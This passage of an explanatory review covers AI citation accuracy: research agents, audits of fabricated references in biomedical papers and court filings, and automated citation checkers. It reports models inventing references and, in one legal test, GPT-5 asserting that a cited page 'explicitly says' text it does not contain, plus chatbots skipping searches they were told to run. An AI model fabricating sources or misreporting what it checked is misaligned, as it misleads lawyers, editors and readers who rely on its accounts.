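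Citations were less likely to support an agent's claims when the agent searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) an agent could make before answering. With two calls, the cited page supported the claim in 79 percent of GPT-5.4's citations. That fell to 46 percent with ten calls and 17 percent with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell less, from 80 to 58 percent. The links worked and the pages were on topic throughout.

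The researchers attribute the lower score to models confusing facts from different sources when they have too many to combine. This is plausible, but a report based on 150 calls probably also makes more detailed claims than one based on two, and it may have longer passages with a single citation at the end. Either would lower the score even if the model handled each source equally well.

### Where research agents lose the source

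*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source research systems to find where errors begin. Each system divides the work among several agents, which are models with different jobs, and information can go wrong whenever one agent passes it to another. A searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report.

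The method compares each agent's output only with what that agent received. Suppose the researcher writes in its notes that a drug works in adults and cites a trial. If the orchestrator then writes that the drug works in children, the orchestrator has made the error, regardless of the trial's results. If it repeats the claim about adults but drops the citation, it has made a different type of error. The other two types are relying on a note that had no citation and keeping only some of the citations a statement needs.

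Most agents made many mistakes, but among those that summarised one document at a time, only 1 to 15 percent of sentences or extracts were faulty, depending on the system. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher also summarised all the documents from a search together, and 62 percent of the sentences in those combined summaries were faulty.

In AI-Q, about 85 percent of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator. About 31 percent of these were statements that its inputs did not support. In the rest, the orchestrator had support for the statement but mishandled the citation. In both cases a reader would see a source that does not back the sentence, but the second type of error should be easier to fix because the evidence is somewhere in the system's notes. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information, and giving it extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes,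 raised the share of properly supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The test used 20 research questions, and the judge was again GPT-5 mini. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 76 percent of a sample of 50 sentences.

### Are AI systems worse than human authors?

AI systems invent sources far more often than lawyers did. Liu and colleagues note that invented cases appeared in court filings before language models, but rarely. GPT-5.1 got one case in 15 wrong.

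The answer is much less certain for support errors. The last column of the *HalluHard* results is the closest match to the medical studies, because it covers only claims with a correct reference. Claude Opus 4.5's rate there was 24 percent, compared with 17 percent for medical authors. This does not establish that the model was slightly worse, because the two figures differ in several ways that do not all bias the comparison in the same direction.

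Some of these differences make the model look worse. The model answered deliberately obscure questions, while medical authors write about their own field and reviewers read their work before publication. The judge received at most about 1,500 words of extracts for each claim, so it could miss the supporting passage in a long paper. Human raters also seem to have been lenient about harmless simplifications.

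Another difference, which makes the model look better, is that Fan and colleagues split each answer into single facts, while the medical raters usually judged a citation as a whole. If a citation is given for three facts and one is wrong, Fan and colleagues' method gives an error rate of one in three, but a medical rater would usually count the whole citation as an error.

The other tests are even harder to compare with the medical studies. Onweller and colleagues count uncertain cases as failures, and Magesh and colleagues count answers. None of the tests separates major from minor errors, although the more reliable figure for humans is the rate of major errors, about 8 percent in medicine.

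For a fair comparison, the same specialists would have to judge citations from both sources without knowing which came from an AI system. They would need roughly 520 citations from each source to detect a difference as large as that between 17 and 24 percent. Smith and Cumberledge took two months to check 250 citations. At that pace, two people would need more than eight months, and the model would probably be out of date by the time they finished.

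## How many fabricated citations reach published papers and court records?

Authors, reviewers and editors can remove a fabricated citation before publication, so a model's error rate does not show how many are published. Several groups have searched the published literature for fabricated citations, and all found a steep rise in the past few years. However, the two largest audits give rates for biomedical papers that differ by a factor of about 30. No comparable audit exists for court documents, only a count of decisions in which a judge addressed fabricated citations.

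### Counting the excess

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, where authors post work before peer review, and from a 10 percent sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

The researchers looked only for titles that don't exist. Their software extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1 percent of the references and left more than five million unmatched. Many of those were not academic works, or the software had garbled their titles. A language model removed the non-academic items, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33 percent. The researchers then extracted the remaining titles again and repeated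 the search, which cut the share to 1.54 percent. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if they found a clear record of the work or several papers citing the same title.

Some real references will fail all of these steps, as many did in Crossref's matching test, so Zhao and colleagues did not call any individual reference fabricated. The unmatched share was fairly stable in all four collections until late 2022, and they took that level as the rate of ordinary errors and gaps in the catalogues. Their estimate of fabricated references is the excess over that rate. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 references went unmatched before 2023, and 127 did in August 2025. The estimate would be 27 in 10,000, or 0.27 percent, although nobody could tell which 27 of the 127 were fabricated.

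| Collection | Main subjects | Excess, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming the trends continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers appear to have scaled up the result from their sample. SSRN's rate is by far the highest but probably the least certain. At that rate, its 767 fabricated references imply only about 40,000 references in total that month, far fewer than we would expect from a collection of its size, so the papers may not have been typical.

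The method assumes that only language models raised the unmatched share after 2022. Other changes may have contributed, such as authors citing more reports and web pages, or more papers too new for the catalogues to include. But the excess was larger in the fields, and in the individual arXiv papers, whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. Across arXiv's subfields the correlation was 0.44. Papers with unmatched references also tended to come from newcomers. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers without unmatched references. This fits the idea that people who know a field less well are less likely to notice an invented title.

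Zhao and colleagues think the true number is very likely higher than their estimate. They did not count references that pair a real title with invented authors, and their last step accepts a fabricated work as real if several papers have already cited it. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and the researchers found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. A search that finds such an entry may therefore seem to confirm a fabricated reference.

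### Individual cases in medicine

In May 2026, the *Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University that identified individual fabricated references. The audit covered about 2.5 million open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

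These papers had about 126 million references, and the researchers could check the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number (the identifier used by the main medical index). Their software retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference. Filters then removed false alarms, such as mismatches caused by abbreviated titles. For each remaining mismatch, the software searched for the reference's title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed the reference as having the wrong identifier if it found the title, and as fabricated if it did not.

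The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025, and papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 reached one in 277. News reports also mentioned a twelvefold rise by the end of 2025, apparently in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

Most affected papers (91 percent) had one or two fabricated references. In a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz and colleagues checked were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Language models may not be responsible for every case. The researchers also found patterns typical of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers in 2025, on subjects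 as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria, that together contained 15 fabricated references.

### Why the two audits differ

Topaz and colleagues found one fabricated reference in every 24,000 they checked. Zhao and colleagues reported a rate of 0.27 percent, or one in 370, for PubMed Central.

Some of the gap exists because the first figure includes 2023, when fabricated references were rare. We can estimate a rate for 2025 alone from the share of affected papers. If one paper in 458 was affected, with 1.44 fabricated references per affected paper on average, and a typical paper had 39 references that the researchers could check, then about one reference in 12,000 was fabricated. That is still roughly 33 times lower than Zhao and colleagues' rate.

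Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the 23 percent of references that Topaz and colleagues left out because they had no usable identifier. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so its reference could enter the audit only if it carried another work's identifier, either because a model had printed a real DOI or because matching software had attached one by mistake. A reader made this point in a comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The reader had searched for reference lists in which "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" appeared as co-authors, and had found a materials science article with at least nine invented references, all with DOIs that led nowhere, and more than 300 other suspicious articles.

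A rough calculation suggests that this exclusion could explain most of the gap. In Crossref's test, matching software wrongly linked 1.9 percent of references that had no record to find. If 0.27 percent of references are fabricated and 1.9 percent of those receive a wrong identifier, the audit would find about one in 20,000 references, which is not far from one in 12,000. Publishers use different software, so the two numbers may be close partly by luck.

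The audits also tried to avoid different kinds of error. Topaz and colleagues designed their filters for high precision, which they put at 91 percent, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are real works. But every filter that removes false alarms may also discard some fabricated references, and precision does not measure how many. Zhao and colleagues gave up identifying individual cases to include those that strict filters would miss, but they may also have included some ordinary errors.

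The *Lancet* figure is therefore best treated as a minimum. An editor can look up each suspected case and ask the authors about it, which can't be done with a statistical excess. But Zhao and colleagues' figure is probably the better guide to the scale of the problem. Even if half of their excess had nothing to do with AI, the rate for PubMed Central would still be about 16 times the rate the *Lancet* audit implies for 2025.

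### Conferences and large publishers

Smaller audits have checked suspected references by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, including the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Their software looked at references that mentioned ACL venues or arXiv and flagged any whose title was less than 90 percent similar to every title in its databases. It flagged references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these and confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 papers, one in ten of those flagged.

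The share of affected papers rose from 0.28 percent in 2024 to 2.59 percent in 2025, and reached 3.7 percent at the last of the six conferences. These are minimum figures because the search left out references to journals and most other conferences. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the ACL's final checks in 2026 found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

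The suspicion was right in only 5 percent of papers with one suspicious reference, but in 77 percent of papers with four or more. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, also found mostly false alarms in papers on computing education, confirming only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated. They also examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data was wrong.

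In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team tried to estimate the total for all fields. The team worked with Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software, to screen about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspect references were real. The other 13 were unclear, often because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

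If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for all of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. Allowing only for sampling error, the range is about 85,000 to 140,000. The true number is probably higher, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked, and smaller publishers have less money for screening.

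### What got past the safeguards

ArXiv's moderators screen submissions for suitability but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that by August 2025 about 2.2 percent of the references in those manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators evidently rejected many of the worst manuscripts for other reasons. But they accept far more papers than they reject, so an estimated 78.8 percent of the fabricated references in submissions still appeared on the server.

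Peer review removed few of the remaining fabricated references. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions journals later published, and 85.3 percent of the fabricated references were still there. That figure probably makes journals look somewhat worse than they are. Unmatched references can include obscure but real works, which a careful editor would keep. The sample also leaves out manuscripts that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references.

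Journals seem to stop many fabricated references by rejecting the whole manuscript. Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She checks for them with plagiarism software and then by hand, which she did not do before 2025.

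Reviewers who are not looking for fabricated references will seldom find them. Most affected papers contain only one or two among dozens of real ones. A reviewer who picks three references at random from a list of 40 with one fake has a 7.5 percent chance of picking the fake. A journal's prestige also offers little protection. Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rates of fabricated references in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and the highest in the bottom tenth, but no consistent pattern in between.

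After publication, corrections are rare. At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of the affected papers. Many of the papers were only a few months old, and the publishers may not have known about the fabricated citations. Sometimes a cited author notices first. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, got a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and gave a wrong DOI. He reported it in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. Researchers whose names appear on a wholly invented work may never get such an alert.

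The latest published figures mostly describe papers written in 2025. Biomedical papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so even the early 2026 rate of one in 277 reflects the models authors used in 2025. Newer models may have reduced the problem, but these audits are too early to show it.

### Court decisions

The usual source for court figures is the AI Hallucination Cases database, which the researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In Britain, a barrister's separate tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

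Charlotin's database counts decisions, not filings or citations. A decision qualifies if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, though Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A single decision may involve six invented cases or only false quotations from real ones. The count leaves out fabricated citations that nobody noticed, that the other side noticed but did not raise, or that the judge ignored. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court warned the plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through his checking software, which identified at least two fabrications.

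When Vaquill downloaded the database in October, people without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries and lawyers for 587, so it is wrong to describe it as a list of punished lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023, the year of *Mata v. Avianca*, to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. The AI tool is unknown for most of the lawyers' entries. Among the 117 entries where a tool is named, ChatGPT is the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 involve products sold specifically to lawyers.

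The total may now be growing more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools. As recently as June, Liu and colleagues described the number of filings with invented citations as growing steadily.

The recent figures will probably rise, because Charlotin often learns of decisions late. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but had only 117 from the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were for older decisions. Judges may also be less likely to write about the problem now that it is familiar. Still, late additions alone are unlikely to explain three successive falls, and better tools are a plausible cause.

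We cannot turn the count into an error rate without knowing how many filings people write with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California. A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. The estimate is uncertain, since one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints depending on its settings, but far more filings use AI than there are cases in the database. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

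Measuring the rate directly would require looking up every citation in a random sample of briefs. The sample should include briefs from before 2022 to provide a baseline, which law lacks. That baseline would not be zero, because Liu and colleagues' checking software found several citation errors in older briefs to state supreme courts.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

None of the audits of published papers measured support errors, which Zhao and colleagues describe as more common than fabrication.

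Older medical studies suggest that support errors are much more common than fabricated references. Baethge and Jergas found support errors in about 17 percent of citations. If that rate holds and 0.27 percent of references are fabricated, a reader of biomedical papers would meet roughly 60 support errors for every fabricated reference. The comparison is loose because one rate is per citation and the other per reference, and the 17 percent figure largely predates AI.

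Nobody has shown whether AI has since made support errors more or less common in published papers, but Zhao and colleagues found a hint that it affects which real works authors cite. Fabricated references tend to credit scholars who have already published a lot. The real references in the same papers also credit such scholars more often than references in similar papers without fabrications do. The researchers suspect that a model suggested many of these real references too. If so, some authors may have cited real papers without reading them.

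Charlotin's database records some support errors, because judges sometimes read the cited cases. Its entry for *Tolbert v. State*, a Georgia appeal decided in January 2026, lists three false quotations, one misrepresented case and one overturned case, but no invented cases. The number of such errors in the database depends on how many cited cases judges and opposing lawyers have time to read.

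## Can software check citations automatically?

Software can find most invented references within seconds, but it also rejects many real ones. It is even less reliable at judging whether a source supports a claim. Two numbers describe how well a checker works: recall, the share of bad citations it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of good citations it flags. Both are needed because a checker that flags everything has perfect recall but a false positive rate of 100%.

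### Does the source exist?

Most tools that check whether a reference exists work in three steps. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a free tool that follows them. First, the tool finds the reference list in a PDF and splits it into single references. Next, a small model labels the parts of each reference, such as the title and the authors. Finally, the tool searches a database for the title and accepts any title that is at least 90 percent similar, letter by letter. It compares only titles because references often abbreviate the names of authors and journals. As a result, a real title with invented authors would pass. The tool takes 7 to 35 seconds per paper on an ordinary laptop. It works offline and without generative AI, because peer review rules may forbid reviewers to upload a manuscript or show it to a chatbot.

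Each of these steps can fail. Badalova and Mayr ran five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 33 bad ones, including some with wrong authors or DOIs.

| Tool | Bad references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
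| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the good ones. HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags were useless in this test. This may be partly because its developer designed it for papers in one conference's format. Badalova and Mayr blame the failures mainly on text garbled during PDF extraction, missing or incomplete database records, and limits on how often a tool may query the databases. The exact rates are uncertain because 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document.

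Untidy references seem to cause many of the false alarms. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers on two sets of references. One had 3,586 clean records from bibliographic databases and 2,500 references the researchers had altered. The other had 2,889 good references and 467 bad ones, all from real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the good references in the first set but 48 percent of those in the second. GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged 17 percent in the first and 47 percent in the second. Shi and colleagues conclude that the two sets gave consistent results, but their statistical test covered only the bad references. Their own tool, which searches the web and scholarly databases, caught 95 percent of the bad references in the manuscripts and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the good ones.

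Some references are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and a checker that must choose between the two will make false accusations. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, a tool with a third verdict, "potential", for cases such as an author called Kate in the reference and Katherine in the database, or a page number that no database records. The tool first looks for a reference among those it has already verified, then follows any link in it, then queries eight scholarly databases, and finally searches the web, stopping as soon as it confirms the reference. It compares the details with ordinary software and uses a language model only for cases that the software cannot settle.

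Li and colleagues included 271 of these uncertain references in one test. GPT-5.5 labeled 174 of them fabricated, while CiteTracer classified all 271 correctly. CiteTracer had an advantage because its developers also wrote the test. CiteTracer wrongly labeled 3.3 percent of the real references fabricated when it read them from a structured file, and 6.8 percent when it extracted them from a PDF.

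Li and colleagues also tried CiteTracer on 957 references that had led two conferences to reject papers for fabrication. It flagged 929 and marked the other 28 as "potential". This is good evidence of high recall, but the set contained no valid references, so the test could not measure false alarms.

A tool's recall depends heavily on which errors the test includes. Hallucinator caught 88 percent of the bad references in Badalova and Mayr's test, but only 24 percent in Li and colleagues'. It classifies references by their title and authors, and about two thirds of the errors in the second test were in other details, such as the year or the journal. That might be enough for an editor looking for invented works, but a librarian correcting a reference list would need to catch errors in those other details too.

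### Does the source support the claim?

To check whether a source supports a claim, software first has to obtain the source and find the relevant passage. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers that found open-access copies of 57.6 percent of references. The tool found the right passage 98 percent of the time when searching only an abstract, but 68 percent of the time when searching a full paper.

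The sentence that contains the citation can also mislead a checker. Suppose an author writes that exercise keeps older adults independent and that half an hour of walking a day lowers their blood pressure, and cites Okafor and Lind only for the second point. Software that searches the article for the whole sentence may retrieve passages about independence or, if the article never mentions independence, reject the citation. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model first rewrites the sentence, keeping only the part that the citation covers, making "The study" its subject, and joining separate claims with "and". The checker would then look for "The study found that half an hour of walking a day lowered blood pressure in older adults."

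He and colleagues tested their method on citations from a set of 1,444 that information science experts had labelled by hand. The method improved the scores of all 18 models they tried, by 10 to 12 percent on average. Most of the improvement came from finding better passages in the source. Making the claim clearer mattered less once the checker had the right passage.

Law has the most detailed tests. For a benchmark called LePhantomCite, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, most of them false. The table shows the share of each type of error that two of the models tested caught in 390 of the 1,300 items.

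| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Cited a series of law reports that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Combined the name of one real case with the citation of another | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pinpoint | Changed the page number within the same case | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
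| Misrepresented content | Changed what the case decided, or used a model's false statement | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Both models worked as agents, meaning they could search and read before answering. GPT-5 kept a list of every citation, quotation and claim in the excerpt, each marked as correct, wrong or pending. At each step it chose an action, such as looking up a case in CourtListener, searching the web or searching the text of a decision. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

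GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent of the errors overall, but only 40.8 percent of its flags were right. The second figure is its precision. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55.

Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, flagged fewer citations. It caught only 62.8 percent of the errors, but 76.1 percent of its flags were right. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures, was the best in the test at 68.8 percent.

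The 52.8 percent figure for wrong pinpoints is much higher than the 18.2 percent in Liu and colleagues' blog post about the same benchmark. In both versions, GPT-5 caught wrong pinpoints less often than any other type of error, largely because about a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

The perfect score for invented cases is less impressive than it looks, because the fake citations named law reports that don't exist, while those produced by language models usually name real ones. But GPT-5 also caught every citation whose volume and page belonged to another case.

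An agent's false alarms depend partly on what it does when a search fails. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of them, compared with 25 percent for GPT-5 and 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The better agents looked elsewhere. GPT-5, for example, could not find the 2006 decision *Walters v. Benedict College* in CourtListener, but correctly accepted the citation after finding a federal court document that cited the case. Some apparent false alarms turned out to be misprints in the original briefs, and the researchers corrected their answer key.

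Checking a whole brief this way would take a lot of computing. GPT-5 needed more than four steps per citation on excerpts that contained about 3.5 citations each. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations, which would take more than 4,000 steps at that rate. GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5 percent of the excerpts, and it often wasted steps repeating searches that had already failed.

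### The right topic on the wrong page

An agent can miss a support error because it never found the right text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) avoided this problem by giving models the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation had no page number. The task was to determine whether the source supported the statement and explain why. Verma tested 14 model configurations on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs.

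The models noticed 93 to 100 percent of the time when Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and 74 to 93 percent of the time when the replacement was another case cited in the same opinion. When only the page number changed, they noticed 37 to 61 percent of the time in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs.

In one example, the citing court had quoted page 364 of a decision about a Trump casino for the principle that judges must analyse statements in context. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something that does not appear there. When GPT-5 missed an error, its explanation contained an invented statement of this kind about two thirds of the time. The model seems to have accepted the page because it came from the right dispute, without checking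 that it contained the right words.

Ordinary text search could have prevented many of these misses. Most of the altered citations included a quotation, and in 92 percent of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the page. A checker should run that search first and use a model only for the remaining citations.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. It raised both recall and the false positive rate for every model. For GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, recall on court opinions rose from 59.8 to 73.2 percent, while the false positive rate rose from 13.1 to 19.5 percent. Verma concludes that the models became more sceptical of all citations without getting better at telling good from bad.

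These results probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the answer key only 84 to 88 percent of the time, and some of the altered pages may still support the statement. A wrong page in the right case is also a minor error in practice. But a model that invents a quotation in support of a citation could easily mislead a lawyer who relies on its explanation.

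Models do better when they can look for support anywhere in a decision. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, wrote 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, in the style of the notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation. Half of the claims contradicted the decision, a quarter were correct, and a quarter added something the decision did not mention. Seven models read the full decision and sorted the claims into these three groups. The weakest model was right 81 percent of the time and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, 97 percent, though Demir and Canbaz had also used Gemini 3 Flash to help build the test.

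Missing support was harder to detect than contradiction. Across all seven models, 4.3 percent of the contradicted claims passed as supported, compared with 15.4 percent of the claims that the decision did not mention. The models had the most trouble with false claims that the court had discussed an earlier case. This weakness is worrying because support errors often involve a source that is on the right subject but never makes the point.

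### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate checker will produce mostly false alarms if bad citations are rare. Suppose that 8 of 100 citations are bad, the rate of major errors in medicine. Suppose also that the checker detects support errors roughly as well as GPT-5.4 detected wrong pinpoints in court opinions, where it caught 59.8 percent of the wrong pinpoints and mistakenly flagged 13.1 percent of the correct ones.

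- Of the 8 bad citations, the checker flags 8 × 0.598, or about 5.
- Of the 92 good citations, it flags 92 × 0.131, or about 12.

It raises 17 flags, and only about 28 percent of them are right. In general, if r is the recall, f the false positive rate and p the share of citations that are bad, then

share of flags that are right = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

A more cautious checker raises fewer false alarms but misses more bad citations. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a false positive rate of 4.1 percent and a recall of 36.5 percent. With the same 100 citations, it would flag about three bad ones and four good ones, and miss the other five bad ones.

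An editor who checks the 17 flagged citations will find five of the eight bad ones with about a sixth of the work of checking all 100. Among the 83 citations without a flag, about 4 percent are bad, half the overall rate. The flags can therefore help an editor decide which citations to read first, but rejecting papers automatically because of them would be wrong, since most of the people accused would have done nothing wrong.

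The same problem is worse for existence checks on published papers, where fabricated references are rarer. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 27 of every 10,000 references in biomedical papers were fabricated. At the recall and false positive rate that Shi and colleagues report for their own tool on real manuscripts, the tool would find 26 of those 27 but also flag more than 500 real references. Only about 5 percent of its flags would be correct. If a model had written the list and invented half the references, 95 percent of the tool's flags would be correct. A publisher therefore needs to know how common bad references are in its own submissions before it can interpret a flag.

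Researchers face the same difficulty when they use software to measure how common errors are. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu first tested models on citations that people had already labelled. Given the whole source, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, found 55 of the 220 wrong citations. It found 113, or 51 percent, when other software first picked out the five most relevant sentences. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also got better results from selected sentences than from the full text.

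Sarol and colleagues then applied the better method to 2,898 citations of the 100 most cited articles in an open-access medical archive, and it flagged 34 percent of them as wrong. That is twice the 17 percent error rate that Baethge and Jergas found by pooling studies with human raters, but some of the flagged citations may be correct. Estimating the true error rate requires the model's false positive rate, which Sarol and colleagues do not report. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of good citations, about 45 percent of all the citations must have been bad. If it wrongly flagged 30 percent, only 19 percent were bad. Both are compatible with the model's overall accuracy of 69 percent, so the result is weak evidence of how common the errors are.

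The labels were also uncertain. The people who labelled the test citations agreed about accuracy with a kappa of only 0.31, compared with an average of 0.73 in the medical studies, so another group might have labelled them rather differently.

### Can a model check another model?

Some critics object that a model checking another model's citations may repeat its mistakes. Both models were trained on much of the same text, so both may rate the same incorrect reference or legal rule as plausible.

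Demir and Canbaz found an example of this in a decision that affirmed a conviction under a numbered section of New York's traffic law without describing the offence. The test claim was that the case involved leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. Most of the models accepted the claim, apparently using outside information about what the section covers. Many lawyers would accept it too, so the label is arguably too strict. But a model that fills gaps from memory will also fill them when its memory is wrong.

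Demir and Canbaz's data also show that models tend to fail on the same claims. At least three of the seven models failed on 290 claims, and all seven failed on eight. If the models had made errors independently at the rates they report, we would expect at least three to fail on only about 50 claims, and all seven practically never. Shared training may explain the overlap, but some claims are also harder than others, and a few labels may be wrong. Whatever the cause, a second model is a weaker check than it would be if its errors were independent of the first model's.

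Demir and Canbaz suggest letting several models vote, since most of the errors were not common to all seven. A majority vote would have done better than most of the models alone, but worse than the best one. It fails whenever four or more models fail, which happened on 158 claims, so it would have got at least 4.7 percent of the claims wrong. The best model got about 3 percent wrong.

A better reply to the objection is that a checker can look citations up instead of relying on a model's memory. For example, it can search CourtListener for a decision at a given volume and page. Liu and colleagues' results support this. GPT-5 caught 58.2 percent of the errors in the excerpts without searching and 84.4 percent as an agent that could search.

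An automatic check works only if the lookup actually happens. Shi and colleagues found that chatbots did not reliably search when told to, and that users could not tell where the chatbots' evidence came from. Having ordinary software run the search and record the result, as CiteTracer does, is safer than asking a chatbot whether a reference is real. The database must also be independent of the error being checked. Google Scholar is not always independent, because it has entries for some fabricated works.

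No lookup or text search can decide whether a passage supports a claim, so any automatic support check relies partly on a model's judgement. Developers can at least limit which sources the model uses. A checking tool in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) downloads each cited paper and instructs the model to use nothing else, but the model may not follow that instruction. In Verma's test, GPT-5 had the text of the cited page and still claimed that it contained statements that were not there.

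He and colleagues use a stricter safeguard. Their model must return the sentences it relies on, and ordinary software then discards any it can't find in the source. Fewer than one in 1,000 were discarded. This keeps the model from relying on invented sentences, though it can still misjudge what a real one means. Anyone who doubts the verdict has only a few sentences to read. The newest models in any of these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their successors will probably judge support better, but readers will still need to see the sentences to know whether a particular verdict is right.

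## What can a record of retrieval prove about an AI citation?

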